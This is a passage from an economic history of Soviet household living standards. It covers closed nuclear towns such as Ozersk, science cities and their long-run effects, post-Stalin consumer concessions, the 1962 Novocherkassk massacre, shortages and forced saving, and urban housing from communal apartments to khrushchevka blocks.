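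Harrison doubts that the military burden explains either the slow growth or the final collapse. In standard economic models, a larger military share taken from household consumption permanently lowers that consumption but doesn't stop it from growing. This seems to fit the Soviet case fairly well. Around 1980, households were probably losing about a tenth of their possible consumption because the rulers wanted arms. But low productivity better explains why living standards improved so slowly after the mid-1970s, and disarmament alone would not have fixed it.

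## 1946 to 1991: closed cities and science towns

Military spending made some Soviet households better off. They lived in towns built around weapons research and production, where shops and housing were good by Soviet standards because the rulers needed the residents to do skilled work and keep it secret.

### Towns missing from the map

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. He put it under Lavrentii Beria, who had run the secret police and its labour camps, the Gulag. By October officials were writing to Beria about sites for two secret factories. In *Atomized urbanism*, the historian Asif Siddiqi (2021) argues that the towns around such sites took their physical isolation and deliberately obscure official language from the camps. In 1954 a decree gave five atomic settlements, including Ozersk in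 the Urals, the status of cities. They still didn't appear on public maps, and Ozersk was long known as Chelyabinsk-65, as if it were a district of the city of Chelyabinsk.

*The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) explains that visitors to a closed city needed a permit and had to pass checkpoints. Anyone who wanted to move there needed clearance from the KGB, the secret police of the later Soviet period. Foreigners couldn't enter at all, and residents had to keep secret where they lived.

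More than 1 million people lived in these unmapped towns, including naval, rocket and space towns as well as atomic ones, according to Raisikh's *Paradoxes of Population Accounting of Closed Cities in the USSR*. That was about 1 per cent of the 147 million people in Russia in 1989, or a little less. Raisikh found that officials counted the residents of closed towns as living in other cities, often in other regions, whereas the Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016) reports that the Soviet census erased the people of Ozersk. Raisikh identified 46 closed settlements in Russia and 89 cities that the census credited with people who lived elsewhere, and estimated the true populations partly from records of when flats in the closed towns were finished.

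### Open science towns

Many research towns were not closed. Schweiger and colleagues count 95 "science cities" in Russia, medium-sized towns where the state concentrated research laboratories, mostly for military purposes. About a quarter had been closed cities, according to the appendix to the published version of their study (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022). Because the state founded these towns in secret, no official list exists, and counts differ. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, gives 65, with a total of 3 million people.

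Akademgorodok, founded in 1957 on the edge of Novosibirsk in Siberia, was the best known of the open science towns. It had research institutes in most sciences and housing for their staff. Zelenograd, founded near Moscow a year later, specialised in electronics. Schweitzer, an American, visited Akademgorodok in 1964, but he couldn't have visited Ozersk, which was closed.

Both open and closed towns offered a wider choice of goods, more comfortable flats and more cultural life than other places. This suggests that the rulers rewarded skills even in open towns, where they had less to hide. If closed towns had better supplies than open ones with similar workers, the difference would roughly measure how much the rulers compensated people for silence and confinement. Calculating it would require comparable figures for the two kinds of town.

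The leaders chose sites with military needs in mind. About half the science cities were in remote places, mostly surrounded by forest to make spying harder. Nuclear plants also needed a river or lake. Snezhinsk, in the Urals, duplicated the weapons-design work of the older town of Sarov so that the programme could survive the loss of either. It also gave Sarov a competitor. Within these limits the choice could be haphazard, because secrecy kept out most of the experts who might have advised on it. Harrison told Schweiger and colleagues that he imagined the leaders choosing sites blindly.

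### Life in Ozersk

Ozersk housed the workers of Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium plant. According to the American website Nuclear Museum, a secret police general ordered its construction at "a remote crossing of two footpaths in the woods". Gulag prisoners first built a construction camp, then a road, then living quarters.

In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compared Ozersk with Richland, the town beside the American plutonium plant at Hanford. In a Carnegie Council interview, also titled *Plutopia* (2017), she said she wanted to know why working-class people accepted jobs that polluted their surroundings and endangered their families. Her answer was that both towns were "wonderful places" to live, and that only permanent plant employees and their families could live there. Coumel (2026), reviewing the French translation, describes them as towns without unemployment, poverty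 or crime.

The magazine Geographical reports that Ozersk escaped the worst food shortages and had better housing and public services than the average Soviet settlement. Nuclear Museum quotes a recollection, apparently from Sarov, that leading researchers received very large salaries and that the supply of food and goods was "quite different".

These descriptions agree, but they don't show how large the advantage was. A fair test would compare floor space, wages and meat sales in Ozersk with those in an ordinary Urals city, but secrecy makes that difficult. Suppose an ordinary city has 500,000 people and 5 million square metres of housing, or 10 square metres each. If the census adds 100,000 people who actually live in a closed town, but the city's housing total leaves out their flats, the official average falls to 8.3 and the city looks more crowded than it was.

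Wages are slightly better documented. Soviet scientists earned on average only about 10 to 20 per cent more than the average worker, according to figures that Schweiger and colleagues cite. Top weapons designers earned much more. For most scientists, though, the flat and the shops were probably a stronger reason to move to a science town than the pay.

In return, residents gave up freedoms that other Soviet citizens had, such as inviting a friend to stay or telling a stranger where they came from. According to the Wilson Center's account of Brown's work, most were content with this exchange and proud of helping to defend the country. After the Soviet collapse they voted to keep the fence and the guards. The Guardian found decades later that most still didn't want to leave, although they knew the local water, mushrooms and berries were contaminated.

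The vote is good evidence that people valued the fence, but it doesn't show that the original bargain was fair. Russia's economy was collapsing outside, and residents had reason to fear crime and the loss of state support. They also hadn't agreed to the risks with full knowledge, because the state treated radiation as a military secret. Some residents later challenged the arrangement, including Nadezhda Kutepova, who grew up in Ozersk and became a human rights lawyer (Brown 2010, *The Forsaken*).

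### What the comforts paid for

According to a summary on the Internet Archive of one of Brown's lectures, the most dangerous jobs often went to prisoners, soldiers and migrant workers, whom the authorities kept out of the town. This suggests that danger did not decide who got the town's comforts, although a review of *Plutopia* in Physics World describes them as compensation to residents for dangerous work and lost liberties.

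The comforts are easier to explain as compensation for scarce skills and silence. Prisoners and conscripts couldn't refuse the work, so the state didn't need to compensate them. A trained operator was hard to replace, could ruin a batch of plutonium through carelessness, and knew secrets a foreign government would have wanted. Replacing him would also have meant sharing those secrets with one more person. Like senior officials, these workers stood to lose their homes and special food supplies if they left.

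Gregory and Harrison's model shows how a ruler with no affection for these workers could still have treated them well. In the earlier invented case, output was 60 × E, where E is effort, and the ruler did best by paying workers 32.5 rather than the fair wage of 50. Suppose that a second group responds to pay in the same way but its work is worth a third more, so that

output = 80 × E

| Consumption of the second group | Effort | Output | Surplus |
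|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32.5 | 0.75 | 60 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 80 | 30 |

The ruler is still selfish, but he now does best by paying the full fair wage because he gains more from each improvement in these workers' effort.

Stalin's state had also tried to get scientific work by force. From the 1930s it ran prison laboratories (*sharashki*), which produced some important inventions despite the prisoners' poor incentives. The atomic project used both prisoners, who did much of the building, and well-fed employees, who ran the plant.

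### The explosion of 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling system failed. The wind carried most of the fallout north-east, away from Ozersk and over farming villages. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Ozersk did not appear on maps.

Officials moved about 1,000 people out of the nearest villages within ten days or so. Over the next two years they moved about 10,000 in all, but didn't tell them why. Many of those who left late had kept eating contaminated food. The plant had also been dumping waste since 1949 in the Techa, a river villagers drank from. The Soviet government didn't publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

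Brown argues that plant managers could ignore accidents and pollute freely because the people they had to keep happy lived in a protected atomic town, while those outside it had little influence. She estimates that Mayak and Hanford each released at least four times as much radioactivity in four decades as the Chernobyl reactor did in 1986. Her comparison covers releases from the plants, not the doses people received, which also depended on where the waste went and who lived there.

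The tank exploded by accident, but the leadership deliberately kept silent afterwards. A proper warning would have told villagers not to drink the milk, but it would also have revealed the plutonium plant nearby, and the rulers preferred to keep the plant secret. A better-run plant under the same rulers would have had fewer accidents, but they would have had the same reason to hide them.

### What became of the science cities

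Russian state spending on research collapsed with the Soviet Union, and about half of the country's researchers lost their jobs. Schweiger and colleagues used this collapse to study whether the science cities had any lasting effect after they lost most of their privileges.

They couldn't simply compare science cities with other Russian municipalities, because the state had tended to choose places that were already more urban and closer to industry. Instead, they paired each science city with the ordinary municipality that had most resembled it around the time of its founding. They measured resemblance with a Mahalanobis distance, which combines differences in many characteristics into a single number and allows for the fact that some of them vary together:

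distance = (x − z)ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) W Σ^(−1/2) (x − z)

Here x and z list the characteristics of the two places, such as population in several past censuses, climate, nearby defence plants and distance from a railway. Σ measures how much these characteristics vary and how much they vary together, and W contains weights that the researchers chose to make the two groups as alike as possible. They also required the places in each pair to match exactly on a few characteristics, including whether they had been closed.

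This gave them 79 municipalities with science cities and 61 without. Some of the 61 were matched to more than one science city. The table gives the science cities' average advantage around 2010, as reported in the 2020 draft of the study.

| Advantage of science cities | Over all other municipalities | Over matched municipalities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Residents with a degree, percentage points | 11.3 | 4.6 |
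| Jobs in research and information technology, percentage points | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Monthly pay in those jobs, roubles | 8,534 | 5,117 |
| Brightness at night, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The researchers use brightness at night, measured by satellite, as a proxy for economic activity. Comparing science cities with similar places removes most of their advantage in brightness and more than half of their advantage in education, so the science-city programme probably had little to do with much of their success. But a real gap remains, and an unmeasured advantage could explain away the difference in education only if it more than quadrupled a place's odds of becoming a science city. The results for small firms are much weaker, and the researchers found no clear difference in manufacturing productivity.

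Fourteen of the towns have again received special state support since the 2000s. Excluding them barely changes most results, but it reduces the advantage in patents by about 65 per cent. Schweiger and colleagues think skilled people mostly stayed where the Soviet state had put them, and became more productive by working near one another. Charles Becker, in *The Fates of Soviet Secret Cities*, also used night lights and found that some closed Russian cities had thrived since 1991. He credits their educated residents and continuing government support. Similar towns in Ukraine lost that support and were more likely to decline.

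The study by Schweiger and colleagues is weaker evidence about places like Ozersk than about open science towns. The Russian statistical office doesn't publish most local data for closed cities, so the figures on jobs and pay leave them out. The study also can't show that the programme made the country richer, because the state brought scientists from elsewhere, and the places they left may have lost what the science cities gained.

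CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, a summary of the published version, estimates that a government would need to pay skilled workers a subsidy of about 150 per cent of the local wage to attract them to the same places. Someone who would otherwise earn 100 roubles would cost 250. The estimate comes from a model of a market economy in which people can move freely, so it is only a tentative guide to the cost of such towns, not a measure of what the Soviet state paid. Still, it suggests why the rulers relied so heavily on better flats, fuller shops and controls on where people could live.

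### How many people could live like this?

Ozersk's shops are evidence that Soviet officials could supply households when the rulers cared enough about the people concerned. Meat and furniture reached this town in the middle of a forest, but it was difficult to do the same for everyone.

If 1 million of Russia's 147 million people consumed 50 per cent more than everyone else, dividing the same total equally would raise the consumption of the other 146 million by only about 0.3 per cent. The rulers could therefore favour the closed cities while taking little from everyone else, so this favouritism can't explain why ordinary shops were empty. But raising everyone else to the same standard of living would have required almost 50 per cent more consumer goods, far more than the 13 per cent or so that halving the military budget could have provided at best.

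## 1953 to 1991: consumer concessions and political quiet

After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors promised ordinary households a better life and partly delivered it. But they didn't want to take much steel or machinery away from weapons and heavy industry, so they relied on higher wages and low shop prices. Soviet workers seldom protested on a large scale until the late 1980s, and scholars disagree about whether these concessions were the reason.

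### Malenkov and the boots

Georgii Malenkov, the new prime minister, announced a change of direction on 8 August 1953. In *The "New Course" in Agriculture*, Malenkov (1953) promised "an abundance of food for the population" within two or three years and better economic incentives for collective farms. American diplomats reported in a telegram that he had committed the government to putting more of its effort into consumer goods without neglecting heavy industry (U.S. State Department, 1953).

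Time's *The Muzhik & the Commissar* quotes Malenkov calling shortages of meat, milk and eggs "damaging to the national security". Soviet tanks had put down a workers' uprising in East Germany seven weeks before his speech, so he may have been thinking of unrest as well as war. The leaders were also getting franker information. Zelenin's *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR* (2012) reports that finance officials waited until Stalin was dead to explain how heavily the state taxed peasants' private plots. The tax had risen from 419 roubles per household in 1949 to 528 in 1952.

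Malenkov lost his post in early 1955. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group of the USSR* (1955) records how Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, justified this to party members in the legislature. The formal charges included seeking "cheap popularity" and harmfully contrasting the growth of heavy industry with that of light industry. Khrushchev complained that people had begun to thank Malenkov for improvements the party had decided on. He joked that some would now say "goodbye boots", but promised that consumer policy would continue. He said heavy industry had to come first because it produced artillery, aircraft and hydrogen bombs.

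The CIA concluded in a study of the Soviet leadership that Malenkov's fall showed important parts of his programme had been scrapped, but that the loud campaign against him also concealed personal rivalries. Zelenin's research supports the second point. Khrushchev had copied parts of Malenkov's speech almost word for word in September 1953, and he kept the concessions to peasants for several years. But he rejected the idea that light industry should grow faster than heavy industry. His annoyance over who got the thanks suggests that Soviet leaders valued popularity even though they faced no competitive elections.

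### The 1961 programme

In October 1961 the party adopted a programme that promised to build communism "in the main" by 1980. According to *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on it at a sanatorium outside Moscow. They relied on a long-term plan whose drafters had calculated how much each person ought to consume.

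| Yearly consumption per person | 1958 | Target | Target year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meat, kg | 32 | 85 | 1975 |
| Eggs | 113 | 394 | 1975 |
| Sugar, kg | 25.4 | 43 | 1980 |
| Vegetables, kg | 74 | 148 | 1980 |
| Fruit, kg | 10 | 106 | 1980 |

By 1980 every family was also to have a refrigerator and a television, and the housing shortage was to be over. Khrushchev warned the drafters against promises the party couldn't keep, but he insisted on promising that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970.

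These targets were more generous, but they still reflected planners' preferences. Experts set "scientifically grounded norms" for a good diet, which meant less bread and fewer potatoes, without asking what households would choose to buy. The promise of later abundance predated Khrushchev. A draft programme of 1947 said that production of consumer goods could rise sharply once heavy industry was strong enough. When one contributor wanted to put education, cinemas and resorts first, Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, asked, "first cinemas and sanatoriums, and then bread?"

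Fokin and colleagues interpret the 1961 programme as a social contract by which the party deliberately bound itself. Almost 44 million people attended meetings about the draft, and because the party had published figures and dates, everyone could see if it failed. But there was no obvious way to make the leaders keep their word. They had planned to raise living standards partly by lowering prices, but seven months after adopting the programme they raised prices instead.

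### Novocherkassk

On 31 May 1962 Soviet radio announced that meat would cost a third more and butter a quarter more, as Meduza's *The Novocherkassk massacre* (2017) recounts. The economic case was that higher prices would help to pay farms more for their produce and would shorten the queues.

The next day Ivashutin (1962), the deputy head of the KGB, assured the party leaders in *Top Secret KGB Report* that the country had "generally understood the decision correctly", especially in the villages. But he also reported protest leaflets in Moscow, Leningrad, Donetsk and several smaller towns. In Vyborg, soldiers arrested a worker who had pinned on a badge that said "Down with the new prices".

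The report's most serious news came from Novocherkassk, an industrial town in southern Russia. About 200 workers at its locomotive factory had stopped work at ten in the morning. By midday a much larger crowd had blocked a passenger train, and banners demanding meat, butter and higher wages had appeared on it.

The factory's manager had just cut pay rates by about 30 per cent. Suppose one of his workers earned 100 roubles and spent 15 on meat and butter. The new prices would cost him 5 roubles at most, while the pay cut could cost him 30. The pay cut probably explains why workers revolted here when the same price rise produced mainly leaflets and grumbling elsewhere.

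Khrushchev sent six senior leaders to Novocherkassk. They had several thousand troops but hadn't ruled out a negotiated settlement, according to the encyclopaedia article *Novocherkassk Uprising*. On 2 June thousands of people marched to the centre. Trubin's *Note by the Procurator-General of the USSR N Trubin on Events* describes how they ignored an order to halt at a bridge where the army had placed nine or ten tanks. Frol Kozlov, one of the six, reported to Khrushchev and asked for military help through the defence minister. Troops then fired on the crowd outside the party headquarters. Siegelbaum's *Novocherkassk Massacre* puts the dead at 24. Courts later convicted 114 people, and the state executed seven.

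The leaders kept the new prices and hid the shootings from the public. But *Novocherkassk Uprising* says they never again dared to raise food prices, and subsidised farming more heavily instead. Their freeze on the price of meat and other basic foods lasted until 1991. The revolt therefore seems to have restrained them more than their published programme did.

### Equal growth from an unequal start

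Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and Leonid Brezhnev led the country until his death in 1982. Under Brezhnev, food prices stayed low, money wages rose, and workers had little reason to fear losing their jobs. Harrison (2001) adds in *Are command economies unstable?* that plan targets became less demanding and penalties lighter.

Brezhnev's government also said it would change what industry produced. Kontorovich notes that from the early 1970s the official line favoured similar growth rates for producer goods (Group A) and consumer goods (Group B). Even if factories had achieved this, households would have gained less than it suggests. If an industry makes 75 units of producer goods and 25 of consumer goods, and both grow by 4 per cent, producer goods rise by 3 units and consumer goods by 1. The consumer share stays at 25 per cent, which leaves the old priorities in place. Raising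 that share to 30 per cent within ten years would require consumer goods to grow by about 6.6 per cent a year while producer goods kept growing at 4 per cent.

Producer goods' share of industrial output kept rising despite fifteen years of official support for consumer goods, reaching 75.3 per cent in 1986. This share is an imperfect measure of the leaders' priorities, because Soviet statistics counted weapons as producer goods and because it leaves out much of what the leaders did for households, such as mass housing, food subsidies and grain imports.

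### Roubles with nothing to buy

The leaders found it easier to raise wages than to produce more goods. If wages rise faster than the supply of goods and prices are fixed, households end up with money they can't spend, a result economists call forced saving.

To see how quickly it builds up, suppose households earn 100 roubles, want to save 5 and spend the other 95, and find exactly 95 roubles' worth of goods in the shops. From then on, wages grow 4 per cent a year and supplies grow 2 per cent, while prices stay fixed.

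| Year | Wages | What households want to spend | Goods in the shops | Forced saving that year | Forced saving so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 104 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 106.9 | 100.8 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 121.7 | 115.6 | 104.9 | 10.7 | 30.9 |

Consumption rose by a tenth in five years, yet shopping became harder. Households also held more cash than they wanted, and the excess was enough to buy about fifteen weeks' worth of shop goods. If they had all tried to spend it at once, perhaps because of a rumour about prices, they would have emptied the shelves even though factories were producing more than ever.

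Goods went to the people who waited in line for them. Soviet surveys cited by Schroeder, in *Behind the Curtain*, found that an average family spent 1.9 hours a day in line. That is almost 700 hours a year, or more than seventeen 40-hour working weeks. Unlike a higher price, which at least benefits the seller, this waiting benefited nobody.

Around 1980 Brezhnev complained in a speech about shortages of soap, toothpaste, needles, thread and nappies. Schroeder blames such shortages mainly on central planning and rigid prices, and partly on the leaders' preference for heavy industry and defence. She is surely right about needles and thread, since making more of them would have taken hardly any steel from the army.

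### What kept people quiet?

The political scientist Linda Cook argued that Brezhnev's government had an unwritten "social contract" with workers. The government gave them secure jobs, stable prices and rising incomes, and in return they accepted its rule. The economist James Millar thought there was a "Little Deal", in which the government tolerated petty private trade, some of it illegal, as long as people stayed out of politics. A family could use its spare roubles to pay a moonlighting plumber or buy meat under the counter. Other scholars doubt there was any bargain and think people kept quiet because they feared the police or were used to the system.

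These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | If prices rise and the police stay strict | If the police relax and supplies stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Social contract | Unrest | Quiet |
| Little Deal | Quiet, if people can still trade privately | Quiet |
| Repression | Quiet | Unrest |
| Habit | Quiet | Quiet |

The 1962 price rise is mixed evidence for the first case. One town revolted but most of the country did not, so a broken promise about prices wasn't enough to cause mass unrest. Fear only partly explains the calm that followed, because the government concealed the shootings and many people never heard of them. But they did know that the police arrested people for leaflets and badges.

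There is better evidence that the leaders believed in something like a social contract. They kept meat prices frozen for almost thirty years, although the subsidies kept growing. Job security is weaker evidence. Soviet enterprises with soft budgets hoarded workers for the same reason they hoarded steel, so jobs would have been plentiful even if no leader had feared the unemployed.

The Little Deal is harder to test because the government's tolerance varied. Khrushchev had reduced it in 1959 by having townspeople banned from keeping cows, goats and pigs. This made them more dependent on shops three years before meat prices rose, which fits Millar's theory, although it probably mattered less in Novocherkassk than the pay cut. Private trade also couldn't remove the excess money, because when a family paid a plumber, he then had to find something to buy with the roubles.

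Surveys suggest that many people supported parts of the system. Harrison cites studies that found even émigrés remained loyal to many basic Soviet values. In surveys from the Gorbachev years, most people wanted the state to guarantee jobs and basic incomes and disliked the idea of free prices. These answers are compatible with both habit and a social contract, since people may come to think the state owes them a benefit they have had for decades.

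### The warning from Poland

Poland had a similar economic system and much more unrest. Władysław Gomułka came to power after bread riots in 1956 and lost it in December 1970 after workers rioted over sharp price rises, as the CIA's *Economic Background of the Polish Riots* (1970) recounts. His successors first offered only to hold prices at their new level for two years, but further strikes in February 1971 made them cancel the rises. NATO (1971) noted that several other Eastern governments also cut consumer prices, apparently because events in Poland had alarmed them.

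In 1976 the Polish government tried again to raise prices, but withdrew the increases after a day of riots. People then hoarded goods because they expected another attempt, and the CIA's *Intelligence Memorandum CI 76-10173* (1976) reports that the government had to ration sugar. In 1980 new strikes led to Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members.

Poles ate almost 50 percent more meat than Soviet citizens, according to Schroeder. So if consumption mattered, it must have mattered relative to what people expected. Repression alone doesn't explain the difference between the two countries in 1970 either, because Polish troops also shot strikers and the strikes continued. Polish workers may have protested again partly because protest had worked before. But force could also succeed. The Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981 and raised food prices steeply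 two months later, without provoking another strike movement on the scale of 1980.

*Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981* (Kramer 1999) shows that the Politburo set up a special commission on Poland in August 1980, and that the party leadership reduced tourist exchanges with the country in November. The reduction in tourism suggests that they worried about Soviet citizens picking up Polish ideas.

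Food came up repeatedly in their discussions. At a Politburo meeting on 29 October 1981, which the Bukovsky Archive's *Poland discussed in Soviet bloc* (2016) reproduces in part, Brezhnev asked whether the Soviet Union had sent Poland the meat it had promised. It was sending 30,000 tons from state reserves, or less than a kilogram for each Pole. He also asked whether the Soviet republics had delivered more meat since his telegram to them about it. They hadn't yet, and the country was also 1.5 million tons short of sugar. In December the head of Gosplan told him that further aid would have to come from state reserves or from supplies to the home market, according to minutes published by the Wilson Center (1981).

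The published part of the October minutes shows that the Politburo knew about the shortages in detail, but nobody in it says that Soviet workers might strike. The leaders may have been placating workers to prevent a Soviet equivalent of Solidarity and found the danger too obvious to mention, or they may just have been dealing with a bad harvest.

### The strikes of 1989 and the empty shops

In July 1989 hundreds of thousands of Soviet coal miners went on strike for better pay and conditions, and for basic goods such as soap. Mikhail Gorbachev's government raised their wages and promised more supplies rather than sending in troops.

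The strikes don't settle why people had kept quiet before. Supplies had got worse, as the social contract theory would require, but Gorbachev had also made protest much safer. Habit is the weakest explanation, because people who had put up with shortages for decades stopped doing so within a few years.

Harrison uses a simple model to explain why the wider system then broke down. Producers work hard if

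reward for working + penalty avoided > cost of the effort

Suppose a miner works hard only if his bonus and the penalty for slacking add up to more than 10. If the bonus is worth 6 to him and the penalty is 5, he works. If the shops are so empty that he can spend only half of his bonus, it is worth 3, and the total of 8 is too low. If the government also abolishes the penalty, the bonus alone has to be worth more than 10.

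Harrison concludes that the rulers gave up on coercion first, that producers then stopped making an effort, and that the miners' strikes were more a signal than a cause. He thinks supervising producers had become too expensive, but his evidence is indirect. Party membership grew from 7 per cent of the working population in 1956 to 15 per cent in 1986, which might reflect a growing need for supervision, but people also joined the party to advance their careers. He makes a stronger case that Gorbachev's government dismantled the command system before it had markets to replace it. Between 1989 and 1992 output per head fell by about 40 per cent.

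The shops emptied before output had fallen very far. Incomes grew quickly in 1990 and 1991 while official prices barely moved, and people with years of unspent savings bought whatever they could find. Enterprises bartered their products instead of delivering them under the plan. Cities and republics cut off one another's supplies by keeping food for their own residents, and many local authorities issued ration coupons.

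In April 1991 the government finally raised food prices sharply. Workers in Minsk, until then a fairly quiet city, went on strike within days. The Soviet Union broke up in December, and in January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices. Goods began to return to the shops, and inflation soon wiped out most of the savings people had built up while there was little to buy.

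## 1918 to 1991: from communal apartments to prefabricated blocks

Housing was probably the largest concession Soviet leaders made to households after Stalin's death. In the early 1950s many urban families lived in a single room and shared a kitchen with their neighbours. By the 1980s most had a flat to themselves, though it was usually small and they had often waited years for it.

### One family to a room

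In August 1918 the new Bolshevik government abolished private ownership of larger city buildings. Local officials then moved workers' families into the flats of the rich, sometimes leaving the former owner one room. This created the communal apartment, or *kommunalka*, in which each family had a room and everyone shared the kitchen, bathroom and toilet.

For many workers this was an improvement, because before the revolution Moscow's poorer lodgers had often rented only a bunk. But seizing flats didn't increase the number of homes, and the civil war had stopped new building. In the 1920s, under the New Economic Policy, private builders put up 70 to 80 per cent of new housing. After 1928 the state did much more of the building itself, while it was also putting its money into steelworks.

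Millions of peasants then moved to the towns to work in the new industries. As the historian Filtzer explains in *Poisoning the Proletariat*, the government spent almost nothing on making cities fit for them. The newcomers slept in overcrowded flats, on factory premises, or in hastily built barracks and dormitories with little heating. The average number of people per room rose from 2.71 in 1926 to 3.91 in 1940, according to *Good people live in bathtubs* (Sean's Russia Blog, 2009), which draws on the historian David Hoffmann.

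### How much space people had

Soviet officials usually measured housing by living space, the area of bedrooms and living rooms. Total floor area, which also included kitchens, halls and bathrooms, was about 50 percent larger. The sanitary norm, the least living space that officials considered healthy, was 8 square metres per person in the 1920s and 9 later.

Living space and total floor area are easily confused. Siegelbaum, in *Housing Construction under Khrushchev*, gives 5.8 square metres of living space per urban resident in 1926, 8.8 in 1961 and 13.0 in 1980. The last two figures are almost certainly total floor area, because a national housing census in 1960 found an average of only 5.9 square metres per person. *The All-Union Housing Census of 1960*, a Russian study of that census, calls the 5.9 figure approximate.

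If living space was 5.9 of the 8.8 square metres of housing per person in 1960, or 67 per cent, and that share stayed the same, then the 13.0 square metres per person in 1980 included about 8.7 of living space. If rooms in 1940 were the same size as in 1926 but held 3.91 people instead of 2.71, living space had fallen from 5.8 square metres per person to roughly 4.0.

| Year | Living space per urban resident, square metres | Per cent of the 9-metre norm |
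|---|---:|---:|
| 1926 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 1940 (estimate) | 4.0 | 45 |
| 1960 | 5.9 | 66 |
| 1980 (estimate) | 8.7 | 97 |

After more than thirty years of planning, people in towns had about as much room each as when it started. The urban population had roughly quadrupled and the war had destroyed a great many homes, so just keeping pace had required the state and private builders to provide a lot of housing. But the average didn't get close to what officials had long considered the minimum until about 1980, and even then many people must have been below it.

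### Outhouses and river water

Stalin's government neglected sewers and water pipes as badly as it neglected housing. Filtzer studied the years from 1945 to 1953 in Russian cities that had seen no fighting, so that he wouldn't mistake bomb damage for normal conditions. Of these cities, only Moscow had most of its residents living in buildings with sewerage. Even in large industrial cities such as Gorky and Sverdlovsk, most people used outhouses that emptied into cesspits or ditches. Every spring the thaw washed much of this waste into the rivers. Most cities also released sewage into the rivers with little or no treatment.

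Most urban residents also had no running water indoors. After a shift of heavy work they carried water from street pumps or wells for cooking, laundry and washing. Filtzer points out that carrying it used energy people could hardly spare, since they already ate too little.

Filtzer's *The Hazards of Urban Life in Late Stalinist Russia* puts these conditions about fifty years behind western Europe. According to figures cited in Filtzer's *Water* (2010), half of Berlin's dwellings had a central water supply by 1873, and all of Sheffield's population had one by 1906. Soviet death rates still fell sharply after the war because the health service used vaccines, antibiotics and strict epidemic controls, which needed far less steel and cement than a sewer.

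Factories made the water worse. In 1937 the government ordered them to clean up their waste or send it to city sewers, partly because pollution had begun to harm industry itself. A coke plant at Kemerovo, in Siberia, had so polluted the River Tom that factories hundreds of kilometres downstream couldn't use its water. Yet by 1941 factories had done little of the work. The most common reason given in Filtzer's list of unfinished projects is that nobody had allocated any money.

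The Karbolit factory near Moscow did have money, but it still failed to clean its waste water. It built a plant to remove phenol, a poison, but couldn't run it without a boiler, a refrigerator, two pumps and four motors. The agency that should have supplied them said it had no planning authorisation to make them. The factory also started building its own sewerage system, but the city council refused to let it use the system until it had built a new pumping station for the city, and Karbolit had no prospect of getting the materials for one.

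The government issued a similar order in 1947. By early 1951 factories had finished 114 of the 356 treatment works due by the end of 1950, and had not started about a third. Filtzer blames both low priority and "planlessness". The Karbolit case supports the second explanation, because a half-built treatment plant used up scarce resources and protected nobody. The Kemerovo case supports it more strongly, since even a ruler who cared only about coke and steel had reason to want usable water.

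### The 1955 and 1957 decrees

Khrushchev's government changed how builders worked and how much they built. In a decree of November 1955, it condemned architectural "excesses", such as towers and colonnades, and told architects to use cheap standard designs. In a second decree, in July 1957, it began a mass housing campaign and promised to end the housing shortage within ten to twelve years.

The campaign's best-known product was the *khrushchevka*, a plain block of flats, usually five storeys high. Builders made some from brick and others from concrete panels. A factory cast each panel in a mould, often as a whole wall with a window opening. Lorries took the panels to the site, where a crane lifted them into place and workers welded the steel fittings together and sealed the joints. A practised crew could put up the shell in weeks, while a brick building might take many months. Because the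 factory made the same few panels repeatedly, the work needed fewer skilled bricklayers and could continue through the winter. Panels were less certain to save money at first, because the state also had to build the factories.

A common version had five storeys, the most that Soviet rules allowed without a lift. It had four entrances, each with its own staircase and four flats on every floor, which made 80 flats. Ceilings were about 2.5 metres high, kitchens measured 5 or 6 square metres, and the toilet and bath were usually in one small room. In many flats, people had to walk through one room to reach another.

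*Khrushchevka* flats were made small so that each would house only one family. Stalin's architects had designed larger flats, but officials short of housing often put a family in each room, creating new communal apartments. A two-room *khrushchevka* flat might have 44 square metres of floor area, of which 28 was living space. That gave a family of four 7 square metres each and left no room for a second family.

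By official figures, the country completed an average of 48 million square metres of housing a year in 1951–55 and 95 million in 1956–60, then roughly 100 to 110 million a year until the mid-1980s. The near-doubling in the late 1950s probably came mostly from the government putting more money, materials and workers into ordinary building, and from loans to people who built their own homes. Prefabricated panels can't explain most of it, because they still accounted for only a few per cent of new housing in 1960. This suggests that much of the earlier shortage came from the leaders' priorities.

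### Who got a flat

Most families applied for a flat through the waiting list at their district housing office. Colgate University's *The waiting list for housing* explains that in the 1960s a family could join if it had less than 4.5 square metres of living space per person, if its building was dangerous, or if someone with active tuberculosis lived there. Sharing an apartment with other families wasn't enough to qualify. The new flat had to provide at least 7 square metres per person.

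Rakhlin, a Russian housing researcher, describes a similar rule with a threshold of 5 square metres per person. A family of three could join the list if its room measured 14 square metres, but not if it measured 15. That one square metre could determine whether the family eventually got a flat with at least 21 square metres of living space or stayed where it was. The rule also gave some families a reason to keep a grandparent registered in an already crowded room.

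From the 1960s, families with too much space to qualify for the list could put their savings into a cooperative, which built a block for its members. According to Colgate University's *Housing in the USSR*, only better-off people could afford this, and until the early 1980s they could join only if they had no more than 9 square metres each.

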